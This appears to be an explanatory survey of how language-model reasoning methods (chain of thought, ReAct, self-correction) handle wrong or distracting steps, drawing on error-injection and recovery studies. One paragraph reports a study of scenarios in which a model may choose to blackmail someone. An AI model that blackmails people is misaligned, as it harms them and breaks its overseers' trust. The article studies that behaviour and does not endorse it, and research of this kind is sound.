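# How multi-step reasoning frameworks for language models cope with wrong or distracting intermediate steps

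## What is an intermediate step, and how can it go wrong?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It usually does better on hard problems when it writes out its working before answering, and researchers have built many methods on that observation. Some have the model act on its working or criticise it, and others have it explore several lines of working at once. These methods share a weakness because the model produces the working itself. Some of that working is wrong, and the wrong parts usually remain in the model's input while it writes the rest.

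### How a written step becomes evidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the text, now one token longer. For a passage with tokens x₁, …, x_T, the probability of the whole is

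P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

This loop never erases a token, so a model that has written something false can only override it by writing more. The next token depends on the model's own earlier words in the same way as it depends on the question.

An intermediate step affects what a language model is likely to write next, whether or not the step is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After "23 − 20 = 3", a very likely continuation is "3 + 6 = 9", because the model learned from text written by people, who generally go on to use a number they have worked out. If the first step is "23 − 20 = 13" instead, the same pattern favours "13 + 6 = 19".

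Each such unit of working is a step, or thought, and a series of steps leading to an answer is a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues got models to produce chains of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the day on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. In a control experiment, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working and scored about the same as with no working at all, so the extra computing time did not explain the gain. The gain also vanished when the model wrote the working after the answer. The working helps when it has real content and comes before the answer, so that the answer can depend on it. Because of that dependence, a bad step can lead to a wrong answer.

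### Four ways of organising steps

A plain chain of thought runs from question to answer in one pass. A trajectory is the whole record of one attempt, including any actions the model took. The main frameworks differ in how they build trajectories.

In reasoning with actions, a language model alternates thoughts with actions, such as searching the web or running code. The reply from the tool or environment, called an observation, joins the text before the next thought. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the surrounding code as a harness that loops through reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering it.

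In self-critique, the model writes an answer, writes a criticism of it and then revises it. It may rely only on its own judgement or also use external feedback, such as the result of a test.

In tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, and an evaluator rates them. The evaluator can be the same model under another prompt, a trained scorer, or an exact checker. The search extends the promising branches, and it may drop weak ones permanently (pruning) or return to an earlier state and continue differently (backtracking).

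A "reasoning model" has learned in training to reason at length before it answers, with doubts and restarts, and it checks its work within that single chain. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) use the term for models trained to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and for models trained to imitate those.

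### Four kinds of bad step

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts bad steps into four kinds. The apple example can illustrate all four.

| Kind | A step of this kind | What it takes to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Let me break this down. I'll work out the first part, then the second, and put them together." | Reading the step alone |
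| Irrelevant | "The train covers 120 miles in 3 hours, so its speed is 40 miles an hour." | A glance at the question |
| Misdirecting | "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 16 more, so it has 3 + 16 = 19." | Comparing each detail with the question |
| Incorrect | "The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, which leaves 13, and 13 + 6 = 19." | Redoing the work |

The rows are ordered from easiest to hardest to detect. Yang and colleagues argue for this order, and their detection tests supported it. They also concede that the categories overlap. For example, a misdirecting thought is arguably an incorrect thought whose mistake is in how it restates the problem.

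Still, the distinction matters when designing a check. The misdirecting and incorrect steps in the table both arrive at 19, but rechecking the arithmetic exposes only the incorrect one, because every sum in the misdirecting step is right. To catch the misdirecting step, the model has to go back to the question. Uninformative steps can also cause problems, though they look harmless by comparison. The ones that Yang and colleagues wrote end with a statement that the answer follows, and a model that accepts it has to answer without any working.

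Wei and colleagues studied the errors models make without interference by reading 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, had reached a wrong answer on GSM8K. In 46 percent, the chain was almost right, with a calculation slip, a wrongly mapped symbol or one missing step. The other 54 percent had major errors of understanding or coherence. They also read 50 chains with right answers and found two that had reached them by coincidence. The model is old, and the proportions will have changed since. But coincidentally right answers remain a problem because nearly every test of recovery scores the final answer without checking the chain.

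### Natural errors and planted ones

The errors that models make on their own matter most, but they are hard to study. Someone has to read through long stretches of reasoning and decide where it first went wrong, and Yang and colleagues point out that even defining that point is hard. Most experimenters therefore insert errors deliberately, a method known as injection.

Experimenters can plant an error in a model's reasoning by prefilling. A reasoning model's text has markers for where the thinking starts and ends. The experimenter writes a bad thought after the opening marker, leaves out the closing one, and lets the model continue. Since the model computes its next token from the text alone, it processes the planted words exactly as it would its own, and can tell them apart only by their wording. The experimenter can therefore control the error's type, length and position. Von Recum and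 colleagues, for instance, plant errors at five points between 10 and 90 percent of the way through a correct chain that the same model had written.

Prefilling requires access to the thinking text. Yang and colleagues could not run their experiment on OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because neither company gave users that access. Both their study and von Recum and colleagues' study were done on open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) from 2025 or earlier, so the findings do not directly describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

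A planted error also differs from a natural one in a way that no amount of control removes: the model might never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call inserted text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from what came before, and off-policy if not, as with a handwritten sentence or one lifted from another context. By that definition a model's own words can be off-policy. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, distract a model with text that the same model wrote while solving a different question. The style is familiar and the content is out of place. (They chose it because a model that simply carries on with the distractor is then certain to answer the wrong question.)

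Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy insertions in scenarios where a model can decide to blackmail someone. They inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, such as an expression of doubt. To get on-policy versions, they sampled continuations from the model until some had the intended meaning. Between 24 and 28 percent of the off-policy sentences had no effect on the plan in the surrounding text, compared with 11 percent of the on-policy ones, and only the on-policy ones changed the final decision much. If the same holds for mistakes in a calculation, a model may ignore a planted error that it would have followed had it made the error itself, and injection studies would then overstate recovery. It may not hold, since persuading a model out of a decision differs from giving it a wrong sum. Text very unlike what a model usually writes might equally disrupt its reasoning.

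### Detection, recovery and the choice of problems

A model detects a bad step if it recognises that an earlier step is wrong or irrelevant, and it recovers if it reaches the right answer despite that step. Yang and colleagues measure detection by showing the model a question and a thought and asking, for example, whether the thought addresses the question. They measure recovery by inserting the same thought into the model's reasoning and letting the model finish. A model may recover without detecting anything, because it starts over or guesses well. It may also recognise a thought as useless when asked but still follow it when it appears in its own reasoning, which happened often in that study.

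A test of recovery must separate the harm done by the bad step from the difficulty of the problem. If a model could never solve a problem, its failure after an injection doesn't show whether the bad step did any harm. Researchers therefore usually start with problems the model already gets right. von Recum and colleagues kept 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models had solved. Li and Goyal select problems separately for each model, and also report a shared set that each of their 15 models answered correctly on all eight attempts.

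Requiring eight successes out of eight makes the test less likely to include problems the model solves only some of the time. Suppose a model solves a problem 70 percent of the time. If one success were enough to include it, 30 percent of the reruns would then fail even without an injection. With eight required, the problem would be included only about 6 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues avoid this selection by running every problem with and without the injection and comparing the two scores.

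Selecting problems that a model always solves also has a drawback. The model probably has ability to spare on these problems, and some of it may help the model recover. Natural errors presumably cluster on harder problems, where the model has less spare ability.

### A toy model of derailment and recovery

A small calculation shows why recovery deserves so much attention. It is an illustration only, and the numbers in it describe no real system.

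Suppose a trajectory is either on the right track or off it. At each step, a trajectory that is on track leaves with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. Let pₙ be the chance of being on track after n steps, with p₀ = 1. Then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)·pₙ + r·(1 − pₙ) = r + (1 − e − r)·pₙ.

This settles where pₙ₊₁ = pₙ, which is at r/(e + r). The starting point lies e/(e + r) above that level, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − e − r. So

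pₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))·(1 − e − r)ⁿ.

Over a long enough trajectory, even a modest ability to recover helps more than a large cut in the error rate. If e is 0.05, or one derailment in every twenty steps, a model that cannot recover (r = 0) has about a 36 percent chance of being on track after 20 steps and a 0.6 percent chance after 100. With r = 0.2, the chance is about 80 percent at both points. Halving e to 0.025 while keeping r at 0 gives 60 percent after 20 steps but only 8 percent after 100.

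*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) writes the r = 0 case as pᵗ, where p is the accuracy of a single step and t is the number of steps. It credits similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose slides include one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The paper uses the formula only to build intuition and states that real models can correct their mistakes. When r is above zero, the arithmetic alone no longer shows that such models are doomed, and the conclusion depends on how large r is and whether it stays constant.

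Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also use the two-state picture in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They train an evaluator that estimates a "break" probability and a "repair" probability for every step, which correspond to e and r. They object to earlier evaluators that treat everything after the first error as wrong, which in effect sets r to zero. Their two probabilities change from step to step and depend on all the text so far, while the toy model's main fault is that it keeps e and r constant.

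The toy model leaves out how one error can lead to another. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, the error rate was 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after a wrong one. Some of that gap may only reflect hard stretches, where any step is more likely to fail. Sinha and colleagues controlled for this by planting wrong answers in the history of a simple adding task. Later accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, though not in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The toy model also has a single off-track state, so a second mistake makes recovery no harder, whereas in a real trajectory the model may have two mistakes to repair.

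Recovery may also get harder with time. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) hypothesizes that when an error has spread through the text and appears several times, the model has more evidence that nothing went wrong. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that misdirecting thoughts did more harm at full length than when cut to a tenth of it. If the toy trajectory could return only on the step right after a derailment, with probability 0.2, the chance of being on track after 20 steps would drop from 80 percent to 44 percent, and the chance after 100 steps would drop to about 2 percent.

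## Why does a single chain of thought tend to follow its own mistakes?

The toy model assumes a value for r, the chance of getting back on track. The natural baseline for measuring r in real models is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which has learned from examples of requests and good responses but has not had the further training that makes a reasoning model. It writes one chain, and nothing outside the chain checks it. Such models usually follow a bad step to a wrong answer, and there are four rival explanations. The model may lack the knowledge to correct the mistake. It may have the knowledge but fail to notice the mistake. It may defer to text in its own voice. Or its training data may contain so few corrections that it rarely writes one.

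### Three early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, found that accuracy fell sharply when they added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark of problems from graphs of quantities so that they could control the distractors exactly. The distractors led models to choose wrong lines of reasoning and made their arithmetic worse.

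In those experiments the bad text was in the question. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied bad text that the model had written itself. They compiled three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When the models judged their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of them and GPT-4 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues called the effect snowballing, because a model that has made one mistake goes on to make more that it would otherwise have avoided.

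In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took a chain the model had written, replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue, and measured how often the final answer changed. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful, meaning that their answers depended less on the written steps.

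An unchanged answer after an added mistake is ambiguous evidence of recovery. The model may have corrected the mistake, or it may have already determined the answer and not used the written steps. The only way to tell is to read what the model wrote after the mistake.

### Larger models and planted slips

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, had 13 models finish GSM8K solutions from their opening steps. They tested each model on a clean and a corrupted version of the same opening, with 100 problems for each of five kinds of corruption. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, separately for the five models that the study puts at about 8 billion parameters or fewer and for the eight larger ones. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The last column gives the rise in robustness for each tenfold increase in parameters, on a line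 fitted to all 13 models. Robustness is accuracy after the corrupted opening divided by accuracy after the clean one.

| Corruption | What changes in the opening steps | Loss, five small models | Loss, eight larger models | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | "9 × 4 = 15" | 41 | 4 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | A result in minutes becomes one in seconds | 15 | 4 | 0.065 |
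| False authority | "The problem author thinks" introduces a wrong equation | 6 | 1 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | The working breaks off at "Therefore, the answer is:" | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Extra steps | Trivia surrounds the correct working | 1 | 0 | 0.006 |

Model size helped most against wrong sums. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, fell from 80 percent to 22, whereas GPT-5.2 fell from 99 to 92. Aravindan and Kejriwal single out changed units as the problem that persists as models grow, but the larger models lost about as much to wrong sums as to changed units. Size made less difference with changed units mostly because the small models handled them much better than wrong sums. With 100 problems per condition, a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

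A changed unit is still a distinct kind of trap. One problem asks how many minutes a man needs to wash 64 windows, and the corrupted working turns 160 minutes into 9,600 seconds. As with a misdirecting step, the arithmetic is right. GPT-4o-mini worked out the 160 minutes again, converted them to seconds again, and answered 9,600. (Some of the questions never specify a unit, so the marking probably counts a few defensible answers as wrong.)

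The tiny loss from extra steps seems to contradict Shi and colleagues' results, probably because Aravindan and Kejriwal used a much easier test. In their printed example, the padded working still contains the right answer, and the model only has to copy it out.

They also read some of the continuations, which helps resolve the ambiguity in the added-mistake experiment. After a planted "42 + 14 = 54", GPT-4o-mini continued with 54 without flagging the error. Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar error a typo and recalculated the figure. Mistral Large proposed to review the working, then redid it correctly without mentioning the error. So at least some of the larger models' unchanged answers came from correcting the mistake.

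It is less clear that size itself produced the improvement, because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models and concede that they did not separate size from training method. Some of the 13 models were trained for reasoning, and none is among the strongest systems of late 2026. The replies are another reason for caution, because several refer to "the partial solution", as one might refer to somebody else's work, and a model may treat its own work differently.

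### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then comparing how often the model reached the right answer. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when the 3 came from the user, but stopped writing without correcting it when the 3 was in its own response.

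The test had three parts: 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions containing mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui summarised the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. This is the relative drop in a model's success rate when it makes the mistake itself instead of the user. A model that succeeds on 80 problems in 100 when the user makes the mistake, but on only 28 when it makes the mistake itself, has a blind spot of 65 percent. A model whose successes drop from 20 to 7 has the same blind spot. Among closed models, the blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

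If a model can correct a mistake in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the same mistake in its own response, so missing knowledge cannot explain the gap for planted errors. Tsui's other main result supports this. He added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's response, which gave the model no information about what was wrong. The blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent on average, and accuracy rose to about two and a half times its previous level. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

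The evidence on natural errors is much less clear. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model can also overlook a user's mistake that it knows how to fix. Even so, missing knowledge may explain many of the errors they didn't catch. Zhang and colleagues found far higher rates, perhaps because a false claim is easier to judge by itself than a faulty step inside a long derivation.

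### The model's own voice

The gap between the two placements could come from the model deferring to its own words or from the mistake's position in the conversation, because the comparison changes both the speaker and the position. The model has to begin a reply if the mistake is in the user's message, but if the mistake is in its own response, it may already have given an answer, and the most likely continuation may be to end there. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate speaker from position, and he limits his claim to "conversational role".

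*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that kept the role fixed and varied the wording. In the on-policy version, each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, called a stub. A different model, Llama 3.1 405B, then corrupted the stub by, for example, moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division, and the first model continued from it as if it had written every word. In the off-policy version, all the models continued from the same set of corrupted stubs, which another model had begun. The stub was part of the model's own response in both versions, but it was mostly in the model's own style only in the on-policy version.

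For ordinary models the style made little difference. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer from 43.1 percent of on-policy stubs and 46.4 percent of off-policy ones, and Qwen 2.5 72B from 41.8 and 39.0 percent. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, which recovered from 66.4 percent of on-policy stubs and 24.0 percent of off-policy ones. Together with Tsui's results, this suggests that where the text appears in the conversation matters far more than whether it sounds like the model. However, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the error in both versions, so even the on-policy stubs were not entirely the tested model's own, and Silver and colleagues warn that a model may find such foreign errors unusually easy to catch.

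Silver and colleagues present their results as good news because ordinary models sometimes correct themselves without prompting. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the corrupted stub uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B's continuation used the wrong rate, then cited the 1.2 in the problem and corrected the sum. But the same results show that self-correction often fails. Without the planted error, the two models of about 70 billion parameters solved more than 95 percent of the GSM8K problems, so the error cut their accuracy by more than half. The three models with 27 billion parameters or fewer recovered from only 9 to 12 percent of on-policy stubs.

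Llama 3.3 70B recovered better on the harder of two problem sets. After an injection, it kept 70 percent of its normal accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 45 percent on GSM8K. One possible reason is that harder problems need longer solutions, which give the model more chances to correct a mistake made in the first 100 tokens.

Tsui looked for the role effect inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer of the network. He recorded the activations at the last token of the mistake for both placements and took the average difference. He then subtracted that difference from a model's activations while it processed a mistake in its own response. Self-correction generally rose with the amount subtracted, up to a point, while a random change of the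 same size mostly did little. When he subtracted even more, Llama sometimes opened a new reply before making the correction, as though its earlier words were a message from the user. This is good evidence that role itself matters in these two models. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

Models also often follow mistakes in the user's message. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics questions in which the user had included false information. Even when explicitly instructed to correct it, the models succeeded less than half the time, although they had the right knowledge. Mistakes in the user's message are still easier for a model to correct than mistakes in its own response.

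### Noticing and responding

A model might fail to recover from a mistake because it never detects the mistake, or because it detects the mistake but cannot do anything useful about it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, separated these possibilities using mistakes that models had made themselves. He had four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters attempt GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, and for each model kept the problems it solved on some attempts and failed on others. After each step, the model gave its confidence in that step and in all its work so far as percentages. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each attempt without seeing the percentages. On a test set with known errors, it picked exactly the right step 85% of the time. This gave 2,017 attempts with an error.

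The models' confidence gave little warning of errors. At the moment of the first error, average confidence ranged from 95.1 percent in one model to 99.9 percent in another. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and in at most 1.6 percent of the other models'. If we pick one sound step and one faulty step at random from the same position in a chain, the faulty step has the lower confidence only 50 to 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect signal 100 percent.

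To test how the models respond, Theron cut each chain right after the faulty step and changed the confidence figures to either 95 or 10 percent. In another version, he left the figures alone and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" identifying the step as wrong. The models then continued from there. He also ran the 95 and 10 percent versions on chains that were correct so far. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

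| Model | Faulty step, figures unchanged | Faulty step, 95% | Faulty step, 10% | Faulty step, named as wrong | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

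All four models recovered more often when the text expressed doubt. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is noticing errors, and that models can respond once something prompts them to. The evidence supports the first claim well, although he tested only the percentages that models write, and some internal signal might reflect errors that the percentages don't. The second claim is too generous. Even when the text named the faulty step, between 57 and 87 percent of continuations still ended in a wrong answer, so these models also have trouble repairing mistakes.

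Tsui and Theron both tested Phi-4, so their results can be roughly compared. In Tsui's study, where none of the mistakes were Phi-4's own, adding only the word "Wait" raised its average accuracy from 32.5 to 70.1 percent. In Theron's study, Phi-4 reached 43.0 percent on its own mistakes, even though an added sentence identified the step to distrust. Theron's figure comes from only 25 problems, all of which Phi-4 often got wrong anyway. Still, the difference is in the expected direction if planted errors overstate recovery.

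The inserted doubt also led the models to backtrack about as often after correct steps as after faulty ones. Another version of the prompt told them to re-examine their work whenever their confidence fell below 50 percent. With the confidence figures set to 10 percent, Llama then showed signs of backtracking in 92.3 percent of continuations from faulty steps and 91.7 percent of those from correct ones. Phi-4's rate was 83.5 percent in both cases.

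That has a cost, which Theron works out. Suppose an outside monitor flags suspicious steps, a fraction π of its flags are right, and each flag inserts a confidence of 10 percent. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the step really is faulty, and L the loss when it is correct. Inserting the doubt pays off on average if

π·G > (1 − π)·L, that is, if π > L/(G + L).

For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56 percent of the flags have to be right. The threshold is 36 percent for Qwen, 45 percent for Phi-4 and 67 percent for Mistral. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the first real error. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of correct steps, it has a 77 percent chance of getting through five correct steps without a false alarm.

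### Training on text without corrections

The remaining explanation is that models may have seen few corrections in their training data. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in collections of training examples. In five widely used instruction-tuning sets, the median example contained none of them, and at least 95 percent of examples contained no more than one. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The low counts in ordinary instruction data are plausible, since people write up a finished answer and leave out the false starts. A model that learns from such text would rarely start a correction, even when it could complete one that somebody else had begun, which would explain why "Wait" is effective.

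Counting words shows only a correlation, so Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent. The improvement appeared on mathematics problems, although more than 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than any new mathematical knowledge.

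A shortage of corrections in training data can't fully explain why models like Qwen3 follow their own mistakes. Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking first, using the same parameters. On Tsui's planted errors, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time with thinking off, 79.3 percent with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 89.4 percent with thinking on. The model had seen many corrections in training, but it had evidently learned to make them when thinking was on and seldom did so when it was off.

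Mistakes in a model's context may also do harm beyond passing on wrong values. Sinha and colleagues gave models an adding task with all the knowledge and the full plan, so the models only had to carry it out. Planted errors still lowered later accuracy, and the length of the context did not fully explain the drop. They call this effect self-conditioning. One natural reading is that a model trained to continue text treats a run of mistakes as a sign of what kind of text it is continuing.

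Larger models showed the effect too, which seems at odds with how well they coped with wrong sums in *Fragile Thoughts*. But a model can correct a single wrong sum by redoing it, whereas with a long record of errors it has to keep that record from affecting each new step. In an ordinary model, every mistake that stays in the context may therefore make the next step a little less reliable, even if that step doesn't use the wrong result.

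## Does acting in the world between thoughts correct bad reasoning or bring in new errors?

In a single chain of thought, a false belief can last until the answer because the model writes all the text after the question. An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools, also reads text it did not write. A search result can contradict a false belief, but it can also be useless or wrong, which gives the agent a new problem that its own reasoning did not cause.

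### How ReAct works

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the pattern of thoughts and actions that many later agents build on. An ordinary agent picks each action from a fixed set A. It bases the choice on its context, which consists of all observations and actions so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

ReAct expands the model's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change anything outside the model or return an observation. But it stays in the context, so it can affect every later action, even after an observation has contradicted it.

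For question answering, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with up to six human-written example trajectories and did not train it further. The model could search for a Wikipedia page by name, which returned the page's first five sentences, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. It could also find the next sentence on that page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

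### One claim, two search results

In one of the recorded runs, the model had to decide whether Wikipedia supports, refutes or does not settle the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With a plain chain of thought, the model asserted that the film was made in 2010 and accepted the claim. The middle column below paraphrases the ReAct run. The right-hand column is a constructed example of how the same run could fail.

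| | Useful result (recorded) | Unhelpful result (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | I need to search for the film and check the year. | I need to search for the film and check the year. |
| Action | Search "Reign Over Me" | Search "Reign Over Me" |
| Observation | The film's page, with the year 2007 | A page about a song with a similar title |
| Thought | The film is from 2007, so the claim is wrong. | This page has no film on it. I need to search for Reign Over Me. |
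| Action | Finish: refuted | Search "Reign Over Me" |
| Outcome | Correct answer | The same page, thought and search again, until the steps run out |

In the recorded run, the agent got the year from an observation and compared it with the claim in a thought. The comparison seems to have mattered, because an agent that ran the same search without writing thoughts still accepted the claim.

The constructed observation contains nothing false, but the agent fails because it repeats the query instead of changing it. Each repetition makes the same search a more likely continuation of the text. Yao and colleagues often saw this kind of repetition and suspected that it was partly caused by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

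Yao and colleagues also printed complete examples of agents getting stuck in loops in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent without thoughts picked up a knife and tried to clean it in the sink while standing at a countertop. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent cycled through the same few commands from then on. Another agent, which wrote only short thoughts about its current subgoal, wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, took a dirty one, and then repeatedly tried to put it on the countertop. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean. Every observation in that run was accurate, so the thought was the more likely cause of the loop.

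### Fewer invented facts, more reasoning errors

Yao and colleagues studied how ReAct and plain chain of thought fail on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. For each method, they drew 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, then sorted all 200 by hand.

| Answer | What the trajectory contained | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
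| Right | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Right | Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong | A reasoning error, including failure to escape repetition | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong | A search that returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Wrong | Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong | A correct answer that did not match the official wording | 29% | 28% |

Searching eliminated invented facts as a cause of wrong answers in this sample, but overall accuracy hardly changed. ReAct answered 27.4 percent of the questions correctly and chain of thought 29.4 percent. Multiplying the table's percentages by each method's failure rate roughly explains why. Chain of thought failed on about 40 percent of all questions because it invented facts. ReAct avoided those failures, but reasoning errors made it fail on about 34 percent of all questions, compared with 11 percent for chain of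 thought, and useless searches made it fail on another 17 percent.

Yao and colleagues thought the rigid alternation of thoughts, actions and observations made the model's reasoning less flexible. They also reported that the model had trouble recovering after an uninformative search. Their search tool was deliberately weak, so a better one would probably have reduced those failures. The samples are also small, and the ReAct percentages for wrong answers cannot be based on exactly 50 trajectories, because they would then all be even numbers.

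An empty search can also lead a model to make up facts. The agent was asked which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. It found a page about the San Marco district of Venice and no page for *About Time*. It then asserted that *About Time* is a 2013 film and answered *San Marco*, which was correct by luck.

ReAct did better on FEVER, the set of claims that includes the film example, scoring 60.9 percent against 56.3 percent. Whether one of those claims is true often depends on a small detail that ReAct can look up.

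Because the two methods failed differently, Yao and colleagues let each serve as a fallback for the other, with two rules for switching:

- Start with ReAct. If it has no answer after 7 steps on HotpotQA or 5 on FEVER, sample several chains of thought and take the most common answer.
- Start by sampling n chains of thought. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, use ReAct.

Starting with ReAct worked best on HotpotQA, at 35.1 percent, and starting with the chains worked best on FEVER, at 64.6 percent. Taking the most common answer from 21 chains, without any actions, scored 33.4 and 60.4 percent. The step limit lost few correct answers, since only 0.84 percent of ReAct's correct HotpotQA trajectories took 7 steps. Neither rule detects bad steps, though, so a wrong answer can get through if it arrives quickly or if most of the chains produce it.

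### How much the thoughts contribute

The case for thoughts looked stronger in ALFWorld. With its best prompt, ReAct won 71 percent of 134 games, while the best agent without thoughts won 45 percent. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's success. They ran four newer models on the game and changed only the worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of games won.

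| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by a placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One of the two examples from another kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
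| Both examples from another kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The placebo was a stock phrase with no information about the task. The three GPT models did about as well with it as with real thoughts, or better, and they improved when all the thoughts came at the start. All four models did far worse when both examples in the prompt came from another kind of task, even though the tasks share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the gains came from imitating similar examples, not from the interleaved thoughts.

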